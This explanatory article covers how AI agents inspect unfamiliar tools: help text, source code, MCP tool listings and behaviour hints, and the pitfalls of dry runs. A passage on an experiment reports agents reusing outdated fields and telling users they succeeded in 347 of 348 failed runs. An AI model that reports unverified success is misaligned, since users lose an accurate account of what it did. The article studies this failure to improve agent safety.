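# How AI agents inspect unfamiliar tools before first use

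## What counts as inspecting a tool before using it?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A tool is anything the agent can invoke to get information or make changes, such as a command, a script, a web service or a function on a remote server. Agents regularly meet unfamiliar tools. A company may have written the tool for its own staff, or the tool may have appeared or changed after the model's training ended. Inspecting a tool before first use means reading about it first, in the help text, manual page, source code or a machine-readable description, instead of running it straight away to see what happens.

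Inspecting a tool matters most before consequential actions, the tool calls that change something outside the conversation. An agent can undo some of these. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, saves a copy of each file before editing it, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it has no such safeguard for changes to remote databases, web services and deployments.

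### How an agent uses tools

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, offers it tools, runs the calls it requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. After each call, the harness adds the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model writes a final answer. In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram in a project's README file, and the model begins by requesting a call to read that file. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls, and all the text they produce takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text that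 the model can take into account at once.

Nothing in this loop reserves a step for inspection. A look at a tool is one more call, which the model has to request.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark on learning how tools behave by using them, describes tool use formally. Each tool has a name n, documentation d and, optionally, a list of parameters p. When the model produces a call, the system computes a result r = e(args), where e is the tool's actual operation and args are the values the model supplied, and adds r to the context. The model sees n, d and p before the call and r afterwards, but it never sees e unless it reads the code. Inspecting a tool means trying to learn more about e before r arrives.

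Many agents work at a command line, where they enter commands and receive results as text. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes between the terminal, which carries the text; the shell, which interprets the commands; and command-line tools, the programs that the shell starts. These programs change files, install software and launch services, and the changes persist after the command ends. A harness can offer all of them through a single tool. For example, the definition of Codex's shell tool has fields for a command, a working folder and a time limit, but the individual programs have no entries of their own.

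The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which servers describe and offer tools to agents, separates description from execution more sharply. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, has a client send one kind of request to list a server's tools and another to call one. The list gives each tool's name, a description and a schema, a machine-readable statement of the parameters and their types. It can also include tool annotations, optional labels saying, for example, that a tool only reads data. Reading the list does not run any of the tools. MCP is widely used, with Model Context Protocol (2026) reporting close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits in July 2026. The version it announced then dropped the opening exchange between client and server, so asking about a server's capabilities before doing anything else is optional.

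The invented example below shows an agent using a command line to free disk space on a machine that stores software builds. The project folder contains a script, `sweep`, that exists nowhere else. Lines with a dollar sign are the agent's commands, and the rest is output.

```
$ ls tools
deploy.sh  sweep
$ tools/sweep --help
Usage: sweep [--keep N] [--preview] PROJECT
Delete stored builds of PROJECT, except the newest N.
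  --keep N     how many builds to keep (default: 0)
  --preview    list the builds but delete nothing
$ tools/sweep --keep 3 --preview billing
Would delete 41 builds (18.2 GB)
$ tools/sweep --keep 3 billing
Deleted 41 builds (18.2 GB)
```

An agent that skipped the help text would probably have typed `tools/sweep billing`, which would have deleted every build because the default number to keep is zero. Nothing in the tool's name suggests this. The help text has a usage line, a short description and a list of options, following the pattern in *CLI tool help requirements*, the rules for Fuchsia, an operating system project.

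### Passive inspection and its alternatives

Passive inspection is reading about a tool, or reading its code, without invoking the function the task needs. The `--help` command in the session qualifies, as would opening the script in a text viewer. The command does start the program, which can have side effects if the tool is badly built, but it doesn't invoke the deletion function. gptme's *Check CLI --help Before Reading Source Code*, a lesson from an agent project, recommends reading the help text first because going straight to the code wastes time and can miss a built-in option that solves the problem.

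Running `sweep` with `--preview` is an exploratory call rather than passive inspection, because the agent runs the tool to learn what it does. The call is cautious because `--preview` is a dry run, a mode in which a tool reports what it would do without, in principle, doing it. Finding out that the mode existed was the passive part. Sometimes an agent can learn what a tool does only by experimenting with it. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives agents commands with scrambled names, so they must infer what each one does. One of its test systems keeps a table of every name, with the behaviour inferred so far and a level of confidence. Experimenting works in a test environment that resets, but the first experiment with a tool that deletes things may delete something by accident.

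An agent can also ask the user, and Claude Code has a tool for this. The user is the better source on intentions, such as whether anyone still needs last year's builds, because help text doesn't contain them. The help text may be a better source than the user for an option's default value.

The last option is to skip inspection and rely on memory from training. This is usually sensible for common tools, since reading the manual for `ls` before every use would slow an agent down. But a model can also call a tool it remembers when that tool isn't available. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports an experiment in which gpt-oss, a language model from OpenAI, received 651 pieces of reasoning text and no tool definitions. It still tried to call tools familiar from its training, most often one for running commands in a container (4.8%). When the experimenters asked for these tools by name, every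 call was valid JSON, the structured format that harnesses expect. A well-formed call is therefore poor evidence that the model knows the tool it has been given.

### Actions that gain information

In cognitive science, Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied Tetris players and distinguished two kinds of action. Pragmatic actions bring a player physically closer to the goal, while epistemic actions uncover information that is hidden or hard to work out mentally. For example, a player may push a piece to the left edge of the screen and then bring it back. Both moves are wasted if only physical progress counts, but the player may have learned something worth more than the lost time. Kirsh and Maglio concluded that a model of planning has to track what the player knows as well as where the pieces are. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases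 With Skill*, found that players later undid a larger share of their moves as they improved, so epistemic actions are not just an aid for beginners.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, carry the distinction over to agents built on language models. They divide epistemic actions into acquiring evidence the agent lacks, transforming evidence into a more usable form, and probing a system to provoke a revealing response. Reading a help text acquires evidence, as does a question to the user. An exploratory call is a probe. Liu and colleagues also restate a standard rule from decision theory for choosing among such actions. If e is a possible look, c(e) its cost, Iₑ the evidence the agent would have afterwards and V the value of the decision it could then make, the agent should pick the e for which

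E[V(Iₑ)] − c(e)

is largest, where E stands for the expected value. Acting at once counts as one of the options, with a cost of zero and the evidence unchanged. For `sweep`, the look costs a few lines of reading and the alternative puts every stored build at risk. The rule has a limit that matters for tools: it can only rank the looks that are available, so an agent with no access to documentation or code cannot choose to read them, however well it judges their worth.

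In practice the two categories overlap. An agent that runs a program's tests is both checking its work and advancing the task, and an agent that opens the script `sweep` may want to learn what it does or only to correct a spelling mistake. Liu and colleagues point out that an action's purpose is not visible in its surface form. However, a log of tool calls does show which tool the agent read about and when. This makes it possible to measure the first-use inspection rate, which is the share of first consequential uses of unfamiliar tools that follow a passive inspection of the same tool. The measure will occasionally count opening a script to correct its spelling as an inspection.

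### Documentation the agent seeks and documentation it is handed

Agents often receive a tool's description without requesting it, as part of the preloaded documentation that the harness puts in the model's context. Codex puts tool definitions in the prompt before the user's request. Claude Code preloads less. According to Anthropic, the model starts with the names of Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools, any instructions from their servers, the project's instruction file and short descriptions of the available skills (packaged instructions, sometimes with scripts). Full tool definitions and the full text of each skill load on demand. MCP allows either approach because, by its own account, it covers the exchange of context and does not dictate what an application does with it.

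One harness may put a tool's description in the prompt, while another leaves the agent to look up the same description. Only looking it up is evidence that the agent has a habit of inspecting tools. An agent that calls a weather service correctly with the definition already in its prompt has shown that it can follow a definition, but not whether it would open the help text of `sweep`, which has no definition. Even fetching a description on demand is weak evidence if the harness requires it before every call.

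Session logs give only a partial record of what an agent inspected. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 coding sessions to see how agents read and write project documents, which is related to tool inspection but not the same. Their method records a project file when the agent opens it with a tool call, so it misses instruction files that the harness loads at the start, websites that the agent reads in a browser and explanatory comments in source code. Such counts underestimate how much documentation the agent saw. They also cannot show why the agent opened a file, which is why Gao and Chen dropped purpose from their coding scheme.

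### What makes a tool unfamiliar

A tool is unfamiliar when neither the model's training nor the session so far is a reliable guide to how the tool behaves now. New tools are the clearest case, because a pretrained model's information is only as up to date as its training data (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Private tools such as `sweep` may never have appeared in that data. A well-known tool can also be unfamiliar if it has changed since training or shares its name with something else. MCP does not require tool names to be unique across servers, and the specification gives the example of two servers that each offer a tool called `search`. It recommends that the client add a prefix to tell them apart, and warns that server names may also coincide.

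With a new or private tool, the model has no remembered call to reproduce, so it must look, ask or guess. With a tool that has changed or shares its name with another, the model remembers a complete and plausible call, which may once have been right, so it has no obvious reason to check. The differences can be very small. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that interfaces to the task manager Todoist differ on whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the most urgent. Every interface accepts both numbers, so a mistake produces no error message.

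Xu and colleagues tested what happens after such a change. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Agents running on six models completed a task on one version, then attempted a similar task on the other. In one run, the calendar's field for participants changed from `attendees` to `guests`. The agent still wrote `attendees`, although the tool definition it had been given listed `guests`. The service accepted the call but ignored the unrecognised field, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event, which had no participants. With complete documentation available, the agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. The experiment shows that an agent can repeat a remembered call even when it has the correct definition. The agents' experience came from the same conversation or, in other conditions, from memory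 files, so the results don't show whether knowledge from training would have a weaker or stronger effect.

The tool definition an agent reads can be out of date. An MCP server may change its list of tools at any time, but it need only notify clients that have subscribed to such notices. Clients may also keep a stored copy of the list for a period the server suggests, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Harness developers also have a financial reason not to update the list. Bolin explains that changing tools in the middle of a long conversation prevents the system from reusing earlier computation, which makes the next step expensive.

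### Three questions that decide its value

Inspection helps only if the agent looks at the tool, finds what matters, and acts on it. If an agent inspected half of its tools, found the decisive fact in half of those, and used that fact half the time, inspection would help with one tool in eight.

Each kind of failure occurred in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Agents that had used a service before seldom searched its documentation before their first write, whether or not the service had changed. When the documentation was incomplete, searching it did little to help. For instance, it listed priority as an integer from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 was most urgent. An instruction placed next to the request made every agent search, but success rose only from 23% to 25%.

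The third kind of failure occurs even when the tool definition shows that the tool has changed. In these cases, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 49% of runs, while agents with no earlier experience succeeded in at least 88% wherever the documentation was complete. One agent noted in its reasoning that the current schema no longer listed the field `duration_minutes`, but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

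## What can an agent learn from each source?

An agent that inspects a tool can learn only what is in the document it opens. Few documents cover all four things the agent needs to know before a consequential action: what the tool changes, how much it changes, whose permissions it uses and whether anyone can undo the result.

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive the accounts that nobody has used for a year. The project has a script that seems to fit the request, `archive_users.py` (invented for this example). The script exports the accounts to a file, deletes them from the database and emails their owners. What the agent reads determines whether it learns this before running the script.

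### Help text and manual pages

Running the script with `--help` prints its help text:

```
$ python archive_users.py --help
usage: archive_users.py [-h] [--days DAYS] [--out OUT]

Archive inactive user accounts.

options:
  -h, --help   show this help message and exit
  --days DAYS  inactive for this many days (default: 365)
  --out OUT    archive file (default: archive.csv)
```

The agent can use this text to write a valid command and work out which accounts the script will select, but not what the script will do to them. "Archive" could mean copying the accounts, moving them or marking them as inactive. The text doesn't mention e-mails, permissions or ways to undo the result.

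The list of options is more reliable than the description above it. The script uses argparse, a Python library that generates the list from the code, so the listed options exist. The programmer typed the description by hand, and no software compares it with what the script does. When programmers write the whole help text by hand, the options can be wrong too. agentfirstcli's *Machine-Readable Help*, a design guide for command-line tools, warns of help text that still lists an option two versions after its removal. The guide recommends that complex tools describe the environment variables and configuration files that affect a command, the credentials it needs and what happens when the user omits an option. It proposes a structured format for this information, but the format has no field for what a command deletes or sends.

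A manual page is a longer reference document that the `man` command displays. It usually explains each option more fully and may cover configuration files and environment variables. Many tools lack one, especially private scripts. Docker's *Using an AI Assistant to Read Tool Documentation*, which describes an early experiment with models such as GPT-4, reports that only about 60% of the selected developer tools had manual pages. For the others, the procedure was to try `--help`, then `-h`, and finally an invalid option, because the error message might explain the correct usage. Every tool eventually produced some documentation. Trying an invalid option is an exploratory call, though, and with `archive_users.py` it would delete the accounts, because the script ignores options it doesn't recognise.

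### Source code

Only the source code shows that the script ignores unknown options. The agent can open the file without running anything:

```python
import argparse, csv
from company import db, mail

parser = argparse.ArgumentParser(description="Archive inactive user accounts.")
parser.add_argument("--days", type=int, default=365,
                    help="inactive for this many days (default: 365)")
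parser.add_argument("--out", default="archive.csv",
                    help="archive file (default: archive.csv)")
args, _ = parser.parse_known_args()

users = db.query("SELECT id, name, email FROM users WHERE idle_days > ?", args.days)
with open(args.out, "w", newline="") as f:
    csv.writer(f).writerows(users)
for user_id, name, email in users:
    db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE id = ?", user_id)
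    mail.send(email, template="account_closed")
```

The script accepts unknown options because it calls `parse_known_args`. It then selects the inactive accounts and writes them to a file. In the last three lines, it deletes each account and e-mails its owner without asking for confirmation.

The code also shows how hard the deletion would be to undo. The query fetches only each account's number, name and e-mail address, so the exported file could not restore anything else in the table, such as a subscription or a password. The `"w"` in the `open` call means each run replaces the file. If the agent ran the script twice, the second run would find almost no inactive accounts and would overwrite the only copy of the first batch with a nearly empty file.

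Larger programs are harder to read because the important line may be several files away from the program's start. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that a tool's behaviour often depends on helper functions and calls to outside services. Their automated checker therefore collects the function where a tool starts, the helpers it can reach and any sensitive operations. An agent can read code similarly, by following the calls that write, delete, send or spend and skipping the rest.

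Code shows what a program does but rarely why anyone runs it. For example, an agent can't tell from `archive_users.py` whether the company has a legal duty to keep old accounts, or whether another team expects to run the script.

### README files and product guides

A README is a text file that introduces a project. Suppose the README here reads, "Support runs `archive_users.py` on the first of each month. Back up the database first." The agent would learn that the script is part of another team's routine and that a backup could reverse the deletion. Neither fact is in the code. The README doesn't mention deletion, although the advice about backups is a clue. It may also be out of date, since people can change the code without updating it.

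The organisation of a large product's documentation site can matter as much as its accuracy. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared how agents used the documentation of several business systems. ServiceNow's API documentation lists every operation without indicating which one suits a common task. Agents that read it adopted needlessly complex strategies and used much of their tool-call allowance searching. Each ERPNext page covers one kind of record, its fields and how to create or manage it. Agents quickly found names there that they couldn't have discovered from the schema alone. The two products also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documentation.

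### Schemas and MCP tool listings

A parameter schema is narrower than help text but easier for software to check. Web services often publish schemas for their operations, and an MCP tool list includes one for each tool. The current version of the specification has the date 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol has since moved to a six-month release schedule. If the company offered its script through an MCP server, the list could contain this entry:

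```json
{
  "name": "archive_users",
  "description": "Archive inactive user accounts.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "days": { "type": "integer", "default": 365 },
      "out": { "type": "string", "default": "archive.csv" }
    }
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "exported": { "type": "integer" },
      "notified": { "type": "integer" }
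    }
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The input schema gives the parameters, their types and their defaults. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol's current version accepts any keyword of JSON Schema, the standard language for such descriptions. A schema can therefore also express rules that connect parameters, such as one requiring another, but it has no standard way to express that a call deletes accounts. The optional output schema describes the structured result. In this case, it includes a count of people "notified", which suggests that the tool sends messages, something the help text doesn't indicate.

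The listing reveals little about permissions. The Model Context Protocol lets a server list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, so a tool's presence is weak evidence that the agent is allowed to use it. The entry doesn't show which database account the tool uses, and that account may have far wider rights than the user has.

Agents can't always get a listing of a server's tools. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 locally installable servers from the official MCP registry and tried once to connect to each without credentials. Only 195 completed the connection, and most of the others never started. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, with a median of eight per server, and none of the tools had a serious schema error.

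A tool's schema can be valid even when its description is misleading. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 gave wrong meanings for parameters and 3,093 didn't describe what their tools return. An agent that trusts a wrong meaning can write a call that passes every check but does the wrong thing.

Shi and colleagues tested descriptions against code directly. They call a tool's description inconsistent if

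Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim,

where Φ is the tool's function and Ψ is the set of its effects on the environment, each as the description claims it and as the code actually implements it. The description of `archive_users` suggests one effect, writing an archive. The actual set also includes deleting accounts and sending e-mails, so it isn't a subset of the claimed one. By this definition, a description fails if it hides an effect but can safely mention an effect that never occurs.

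Shi and colleagues' checker judged 9.93% of 19,200 tools to have descriptions inconsistent with their code. Most of these had mismatched functions, especially described functions that the code couldn't perform, so hidden effects are less common than the overall figure suggests. The checker used language models to make the judgements. To reduce bias, it prompted them once to judge whether the description matched the code and once to judge whether it didn't, then added a deciding step when the answers conflicted. The proportion is lower than in Wang and colleagues' survey partly because that survey counted servers rather than tools, and a server with eight tools has eight chances to contain a mistake.

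Tool listings can be long. Bump.sh's *4 rules to build an efficient MCP server* reports that the listing for 27 tools on GitHub's server takes up nearly 18,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 670 per tool.

### The four behaviour hints

The annotations in the listing are the only standard MCP fields that describe a tool's effects in a form that software can act on. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, a reference for the official Python development kit, defines four of them:

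| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Correct value for `archive_users` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things as well as add them | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | true |

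The hints on destruction and repetition matter only if the tool isn't read-only. The defaults are cautious, so a client should assume the worst about a tool without annotations. The correct values for `archive_users` happen to equal the defaults, so a client would treat the tool the same way whether the programmer labelled it carefully or not at all. A label changes a client's assumptions mainly when it marks a tool as safer than the default.

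A dishonest server would fake those same reassuring labels. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the development kit's reference adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. A company can reasonably rely on the labels of its own internal servers. But a "read-only" label from an unknown server shouldn't be a reason to skip a confirmation, because the tool may delete files anyway.

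Many servers provide no annotations. In Afsar's random sample, 58.8% of tools had none. Annotation varied by server rather than by tool, with 72 servers annotating every tool and 122 annotating none. In a smaller, hand-picked set that included well-known servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so a developer who tests an agent with popular servers will overestimate how often tools are annotated.

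In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied destructive tools, which they defined as those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70% of these tools in the registry have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server, with a 95% interval from 43% to 88%. Another 20% have the label but no confirmation step. The interval is wide because their automated scan missed many destructive tools. Among those it found, about one in twenty was wrongly labelled as read-only or non-destructive and ran without asking a person, even when the application didn't ask either.

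Annotations also describe a tool as a whole, while the risk depends on the particular call. A call to `archive_users` with `days` set to 100,000 would probably select no accounts, but the tool's annotations would be the same. The protocol's maintainers are discussing whether servers should be able to provide some annotations when a tool is called.

### Server instructions

A server can also send instructions, an optional text about using its tools together. For example, the company's server could send an instruction to call `backup_database` before `archive_users`. A single tool's description is a poor place for that instruction, because an agent might read it only after deciding to skip the backup. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends using instructions to explain the order of steps, limits that several tools share, and dependencies between tools. GitHub (2025) describes the same uses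 for its own server.

Earlier versions of the protocol delivered the server's instructions during an opening exchange, which the current version has dropped. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) specifies that servers send them in reply to an optional request, `server/discover`. The reply normally also includes the server's name and version, which the server reports itself and the protocol doesn't verify. A client that never sends the request doesn't receive the instructions, as modelcontextprotocol.info's *Server Instructions in Practice* points out. A client that does receive them may leave them out of the model's prompt, or keep using an old copy after the developer has changed the text.

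Some evidence suggests that models follow instructions they receive. Model Context Protocol (2025) reported 40 sessions in which agents reviewed code changes on GitHub using a recommended three-step workflow. GPT-5-Mini followed the workflow in 8 of 10 sessions with the instructions and 2 of 10 without them. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 9 of 10 with them and 10 of 10 without. modelcontextprotocol.info calculated that chance could plausibly explain the combined difference (p = 0.155), but is a less plausible explanation for the difference in GPT-5-Mini alone (p = 0.023). The harness supplied the instructions, so these sessions don't measure whether agents would inspect them on their own. The official advice is to enforce critical steps in software.

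### How to find a dry-run option

A dry run would be useful here, since it could list the accounts before the script deletes them. An agent can start by checking the tool's help text for one. Common names include `--dry-run`, `--preview`, `--check` and `--simulate`, and some programs use a subcommand such as `plan` instead. Complex programs often have different help for each subcommand, so the agent should read the help for the exact command it intends to run. On an MCP server, a preview may be a parameter in the input schema or a separate tool. None of the four hints indicates whether one exists.

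If the help text lists no preview option, the agent can check the source code for one. In `archive_users.py`, two calls to `add_argument` define every option except `--help`, and neither is a preview. The imported `company` module could still read an environment variable that turns off changes to the database, so the agent would have to check that module before ruling out a test mode.

When the help text lists a preview option, the code shows what the option covers. Suppose a later version of the script had a `--preview` option that disabled only the `DELETE` line. Run with that option, the script would keep the accounts but still e-mail every owner that their account had closed. An agent should therefore find each effect in the code and check that the option prevents it.

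Guessing that a flag exists is unsafe because programs treat unknown options differently. Many stop with an error, which does no harm, but `archive_users.py` ignores them, so `python archive_users.py --dry-run` would delete the accounts and send the e-mails. The same flag can also do different things in different commands. In the version-control program Git, `git clean -n` lists the files it would delete, but `git commit -n` makes a real commit and skips the checks that normally run first.

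The same can happen with MCP. The input schema above doesn't forbid additional properties, so a call with `"dry_run": true` is valid even though the tool has no such parameter. The server could ignore the extra property and carry out the action, just as the calendar service in Xu and colleagues' experiment accepted an unrecognised field. If the schema included `"additionalProperties": false`, a server that checks its inputs, as the specification requires, would reject the call before running the tool.

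An agent that finds no preview can sometimes make its own. Here the source contains the query that selects the accounts. With read-only access to the database, the agent could run `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM users WHERE idle_days > 365` and tell the user how many accounts the script would delete.

### What source code cannot show

An agent can read all of `archive_users.py` and still not know everything the script will do. The `company` module chooses the database, perhaps from an environment variable, so the same code could act on test data or on real customers. The database may also have its own rules, such as deleting a customer's orders whenever someone deletes the account, and these may not appear in any Python file. An agent therefore has to read configuration and database definitions as well as code. It should also check that the file it reads is the copy that will run, because an installed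 program can be older or newer than the source in the project folder.

The installed file of a compiled program contains machine instructions instead of readable source. If the program is open source, the agent may be able to download the code for that version, but if it is closed, the agent depends on documentation. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (Han, Uzuoka and Ueda, 2026) describes connecting agents to PFC, a closed commercial program that simulates granular materials such as sand. PFC's commands rarely appear in training data, so a model may get them wrong. Han and colleagues therefore gave the agent one tool for searching the program's manual and another for browsing it level by level. The agent can use the manual to correct its syntax, but it may not learn about a command's hidden effects, because the manual covers only what its writers chose to document.

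Remote services usually hide their code, and even if the developers publish it, an agent can't confirm that the service runs that version. In August 2026, Afsar found that 49.7% of the 24,135 servers in the MCP registry were available only remotely. Shi and colleagues assume that the model never sees a tool's code while planning. This is true for these servers but less so for servers that run on the user's own machine, where a coding agent with command-line access can often open the installed package.

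### A reading order and a stopping rule

A sensible order starts with what is cheap to read and moves towards what is most informative:

1. Read any description, schema, hints and instructions already in the context.
2. Read the help text for the exact command, noting the defaults and any preview option.
3. Open the source code, if available, and look for calls that write, delete, send or spend.
4. Follow those calls into helper functions and configuration.
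5. Check the README or manual for the tool's purpose, prerequisites and ways to undo its effects.

This agrees with gptme's advice to read help text before source code. For a tool that only displays information, the agent can often stop after the help text. For a consequential action, a short description such as "Archive inactive user accounts" isn't enough, because it fits both a harmless tool and a destructive one. If the agent can't read the code, it should skip to the documentation.

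The agent should stop reading when nothing left to read could change its decision. This follows from the decision rule that Liu and colleagues restate, since further reading would take effort and bring no benefit. With `archive_users.py`, the agent can stop at step 3. The user asked for an archive, but the script also deletes accounts and emails customers, so the agent should check with the user before running it. Reading the `mail` module might reveal the wording of the messages, but the agent would still have to ask.

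An agent needs to keep reading even when a tool looks safe. If the script had only exported the accounts, the agent would still need to check which database the script used and where it put the file of personal data. If the available documents don't answer these questions, the agent should ask the user or find a reversible way to do the task, such as writing its own export that leaves the accounts in place.

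| Source | What it reveals | What it often misses | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help text | Options, defaults, correct usage | Side effects, permissions, ways to undo | A few lines to several screens |
| Manual page | Options in detail, sometimes configuration files | Local changes; many tools have no page | Several pages, sometimes far more |
| Source code | Effects and their order, undocumented options | Purpose, live settings, remote code | 14 lines here, often thousands |
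| README | Purpose, setup, routine use | Exact effects, recent changes | One to several pages |
| Parameter schema | Names, types and allowed values | Effects of a valid call | A few lines per parameter |
| MCP tool listing | Description, schemas, behaviour hints | Hidden effects, whether the hints are true | About 670 tokens per tool on GitHub's server |
| Server instructions | Order of tools, shared limits | Details of individual tools | A few sentences |

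## When is looking at a tool not harmless?

Reading the help text before the source code, as gptme recommends, assumes that asking for help is safe. It usually is, but `--help` is only a convention. The operating system passes it to the program like any other argument, and the program's code determines what happens next. Several other steps that look like reading also start a program.

### Help requests that run the tool

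Suppose a project contains this short invented script, `tools/reset_demo`:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
dropdb demo
createdb demo
psql -d demo -f demo.sql
```

The script `tools/reset_demo` deletes a database called `demo`, creates an empty one and fills it from a file. It ignores its arguments, so running it with `--help` does the same thing and erases anything people have added since the last reset. Other scripts treat `--help` as a value, so one that expects a project name as its first argument might create a project called `--help`.

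A script that supports `--help` may do some work before it prints anything. Python runs a file from top to bottom, and argparse prints the help text and exits only when the script reaches the line that parses the arguments. In `archive_users.py`, that line comes before the database query, so `--help` deletes nothing. But the script imports the `company` package even earlier, so anything that package does on loading, such as connecting to the database, happens even when the agent only wants the help text.

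Established command-line programs nearly always handle `--help` properly. The exceptions are mostly short private scripts written for one job, which are also the tools a model is least likely to know. gptme's advice makes sense for a large published program, but a small local script is quick to read, so the agent should open the file first.

This kind of accident can be easy to miss in a session log. Suppose an agent runs `tools/reset_demo --help`, which deletes the database, and then runs `tools/reset_demo`. The log still appears to show a careful first use, and it would count as one in the first-use inspection rate.

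### Viewers that run what they describe

Python's documentation viewer, `pydoc`, imports a module to find its documentation. According to the official *pydoc* reference, this executes any module-level code (code outside functions and classes). Programmers can prevent this by putting a script's working part under `if __name__ == '__main__':`, so that it runs only when someone starts the file as a script.

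`archive_users.py` has no such guard. Running it with `--help` prints the help text and stops, but `python -m pydoc ./archive_users.py` would delete the inactive accounts and email their owners. `pydoc` imports the file, which runs all of its code, and the script ignores arguments it doesn't recognise, so nothing stops it before the deletion.

One advantage of `pydoc` over opening a file is that it documents the version of a module that Python would import. An agent can get this benefit without the risk by locating a top-level module with Python's `importlib.util.find_spec`, which doesn't import it, and then opening that copy as text.

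Inspecting a compiled program can also run it. The Linux command `ldd` lists the shared libraries that a program needs. It normally gets the list from the dynamic linker, the component that loads libraries when a program starts, without running the program. However, a program can specify a different loader, and some versions of `ldd` then try to execute the program directly. The original version did this until release 2.27 of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, although most distributions shipped a modified version that didn't. The manual page, *ldd(1)*, advises against ever using the command on an untrusted program. It suggests `objdump -p` instead, which reads the file without running it but lists only the libraries that the program needs directly, not the ones those libraries need.

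### Starting a server to see its tools

Reading an MCP tool list doesn't run any of the tools, but a server on the user's own machine has to be started before it can list them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), like the protocol's November 2025 specification, describes the standard arrangement for local servers, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output. Unless the client restricts it, the server runs with the user's permissions, so it can read files or contact other computers before it lists any tools. To get the tool lists of 400 randomly chosen local servers for a survey, Afsar had to try to start 400 programs from the public registry.

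The command that launches the server may also do other things. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal to change the standard, describes "one-click" installation, in which a client can execute embedded commands the user has never seen. It also warns that users may get used to running anything labelled an MCP server without checking it.

Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends running local servers in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can execute and access. An agent that only needs a list of a server's tools may not have to start the server, since the package's source code or published documentation often includes one. Requesting the list from a remote server runs none of the server's code on the user's machine, but the request reaches the server's operator and may include the user's credentials.

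### What a dry run can still do

In a dry run, the agent invokes the tool and relies on the tool's own code to hold back the changes. How much that code holds back varies widely:

| Dry run | What it holds back | What can still run | What it can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| `make -n` | Most recipe lines | Lines that start with `+` or contain `$(MAKE)`, updates to included makefiles, `$(shell ...)` calls | Anything those commands contact |
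| `terraform plan` | The proposed changes | Provider plugins, programs named in `external` data sources | Cloud services, the stored state |
| `kubectl --dry-run=client` | Sending the object to be stored | `kubectl` itself | The cluster |
| `kubectl --dry-run=server` | Storing the object | The server's checks, including webhooks | The cluster and the webhooks' services |
| `ansible-playbook --check` | Changes by most tasks | Tasks marked `check_mode: false` | The managed machines |
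| PowerShell `-WhatIf` | Changes inside a `ShouldProcess` check | All code outside such a check | Anything that code contacts |
| `pip install --dry-run` | Installing the packages | Build code from source packages | The package index, anything the build code contacts |

**GNU make** builds software by following recipes, which are lists of shell commands in a file called a makefile. With `-n`, it prints the commands instead of running them, apart from the exceptions that GNU documents in the program's manual. The exception for `$(MAKE)` has a purpose. It lets make start copies of itself in subfolders, and these copies also receive the `-n` option and print their own recipes. But the exception applies to the whole line:

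```make
clean:
	rm -rf build
	$(MAKE) -C docs clean && rm -rf cache
```

Here `make -n clean` deletes `cache` but not the `build` folder. The second command line contains `$(MAKE)`, so the shell runs the whole line, including the deletion that follows if the nested make succeeds.

**Terraform** manages cloud infrastructure from configuration files. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, running `terraform plan` proposes changes without carrying them out, but it reads the current state of existing remote objects. An agent that runs it therefore needs working credentials and sends real requests to cloud services. By default, Terraform also locks its stored record of the infrastructure while planning, so a colleague's command may have to wait.

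An agent can save a Terraform plan to a file and later apply exactly that plan. This is safer than previewing the changes and then running a fresh `apply` without reviewing its plan, because someone else may change the infrastructure in between. However, the saved file contains the full configuration and any sensitive values in readable form, even those Terraform hid on screen, so the agent shouldn't leave it in a shared folder.

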